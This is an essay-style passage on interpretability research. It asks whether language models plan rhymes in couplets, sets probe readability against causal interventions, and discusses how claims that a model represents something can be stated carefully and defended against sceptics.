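In language models, planning usually means preparing for a word that comes later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a state that encodes the future word and influences whether the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require the state to cause the later word and to shape the text before it. The Qwen-3 models they studied that could plan had features for words such as "accountant", and these features made the models write "an" rather than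 "a" beforehand. Planning ability grew with model size, but in rhyming couplets even large models seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read from a model's internal state with what the model uses. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and had them write the second. They used a linear probe to predict the rhyming word from the state at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared. They then replaced that state with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme.

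| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Second lines that took the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Close to none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Close to none |

Qwen and Llama continued to rely on the state at the rhyme word, and replacing that state did change the rhyme. In Gemma, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Gemma's figure of 63 per cent comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent, but the difference from the other two models is clear.

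The meaning of Gemma's state at the line break is less clear. It could be a plan ("the next line will end in 'night'") or a memory ("the last line ended in '-ight'"). Replacing the state would change the rhyme in either case, so that test can't distinguish them. Hanna and Ameisen's second requirement would help, because a planned word should affect the words that lead up to it, as "accountant" affects the choice of "an".

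### Four risky inferences

The results from Qwen and Llama show that we can't infer use from the success of a probe. To infer use, we need to intervene on the same state during the task in question and get the specific answer the new content predicts. A failed intervention, however, doesn't rule out use. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of a single attention head at Gemma's line break, there was no measurable effect. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word also had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of trials.

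A content's use in one task, or even several, doesn't show that it is generally available. If a state serves a share $V$ of some set of tasks, the chance that $n$ tasks drawn at random will all follow a swap is $V^n$. If $V$ is one half, four successes in a row happen one time in sixteen. It would take 29 successes in a row to reject a share of nine tenths or less at the usual 5 per cent level. The inference also requires a random sample of tasks from the set, but researchers usually choose tasks that they expect to work. A sound alternative is to find and test a shared mechanism, such as a format that all the tasks in the set have been shown to use.

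Failure on a task doesn't show that a content is absent. Models can fail to state facts that their internal scores favour, and may state them when asked a different question. Failure usually supports only a narrower conclusion, such as that the model couldn't use the content for this task in a single pass. To support the stronger claim that the model hasn't stored a fact, researchers could teach the same model some invented facts in several formats. If their tests reliably find those facts but no trace of the one in question, its absence becomes much more likely.

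A model can also be confident of something it represents only weakly, because how easily we can read a belief is separate from how strongly the model holds it. In the exclusive-or code, the two activations together completely determine the language, yet the best linear probe always gives Spanish a probability of one half. Conversely, a weak belief would be very easy to read if a single activation equalled 0.6 whenever the model considered Spanish 60 per cent likely. The size of an activation isn't necessarily a measure of confidence either, since it might reflect how relevant the language is to the next word.

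Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tests for whether a model has degrees of belief. The values read from the model should roughly obey the laws of probability, so those for "Spanish" and "not Spanish" should add up to about 1, and over many cases they should be accurate as probabilities. They should also rise with the evidence, for instance as a short ambiguous phrase grows into a long Spanish paragraph, and changing them should make the model's answers more or less cautious. If the values pass these tests, we can treat them as a measure of confidence.

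### How to state an attribution

A careful attribution specifies the content, the state that carries it, the reader, the set of tasks, and how much computation the reader needs to extract the content. The couplets show what each part adds.

| Part | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The rhyme for the second line | The rhyme for the second line |
| State | Residual stream at the line break, around layer 33 | Residual stream at the line break |
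| Reader | A linear probe and the model's later layers | A linear probe |
| Tasks | Completing couplets | None found |
| Cost | For the probe, weighted sums that it learned from 1,000 couplets; for the model, at most the layers that remain | For the probe, weighted sums that it learned from 1,000 couplets |

If we left out the reader and the tasks, the two models would seem nearly identical, and "represents the rhyme at the line break" would falsely suggest that we could change Qwen's rhyme there. Saying "the rhyme" rather than "the planned word" also avoids claiming more than the experiment established.

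The strength of the evidence belongs in a separate statement. Harding notes that experiments support claims about representation to different degrees, and that how much support we demand depends on what we want to explain. Using only five pairs of prompts makes us less certain about Gemma's state but doesn't affect how explicit that state is. Testing fifty pairs might tell us much more about the state without making it any more available. A team that needs a yes-or-no verdict can still set a threshold for its purpose, once it has stated these parts.

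### Is attribution now too cheap?

A sceptic may say that if explicitness is only a matter of degree, everything represents everything to some degree. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that calling every intermediate state a representation makes the representational theory of mind "utterly vacuous". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing is just carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. The sceptic can add that, on this view, untrained networks could represent it too.

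This is a fair objection to a measure of ease alone, since a probe may easily read a state that the system never uses. Requiring the state to play a role in the system's behaviour excludes such cases, but some trivial ones remain. The activations that enter a transformer's first layer contain little more than the list of tokens. Yet they carry information about the language, the model uses it, and changing them changes the answers, so they seem to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. A yes-or-no test would treat them the same as a state in a middle layer that a single unit can read.

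Here the graded notion is the more demanding one. It separates the two states by how much computation remains before the model can use the language. The sceptic can decide whether to call the first state a representation, because the remaining computation is the same either way. The sceptic is right to reject the bare claim that a state represents something "to some degree", which is true of almost any state and predicts nothing. The claim about Gemma predicts that replacing a particular state will change the rhyme, and an experiment could have refuted it.

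Other sceptics doubt that a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a definite meaning, and that language models lack the right kind. For example, the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" in "A bat is stuck in the window" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If they are right, a model that writes "The passage is in Spanish" hasn't literally said anything. But the model's later layers can use an internal state without interpreting a speaker, and the language of a passage is a property of the text itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. A model's report could therefore still be evidence about its internal states, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence about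 the temperature.
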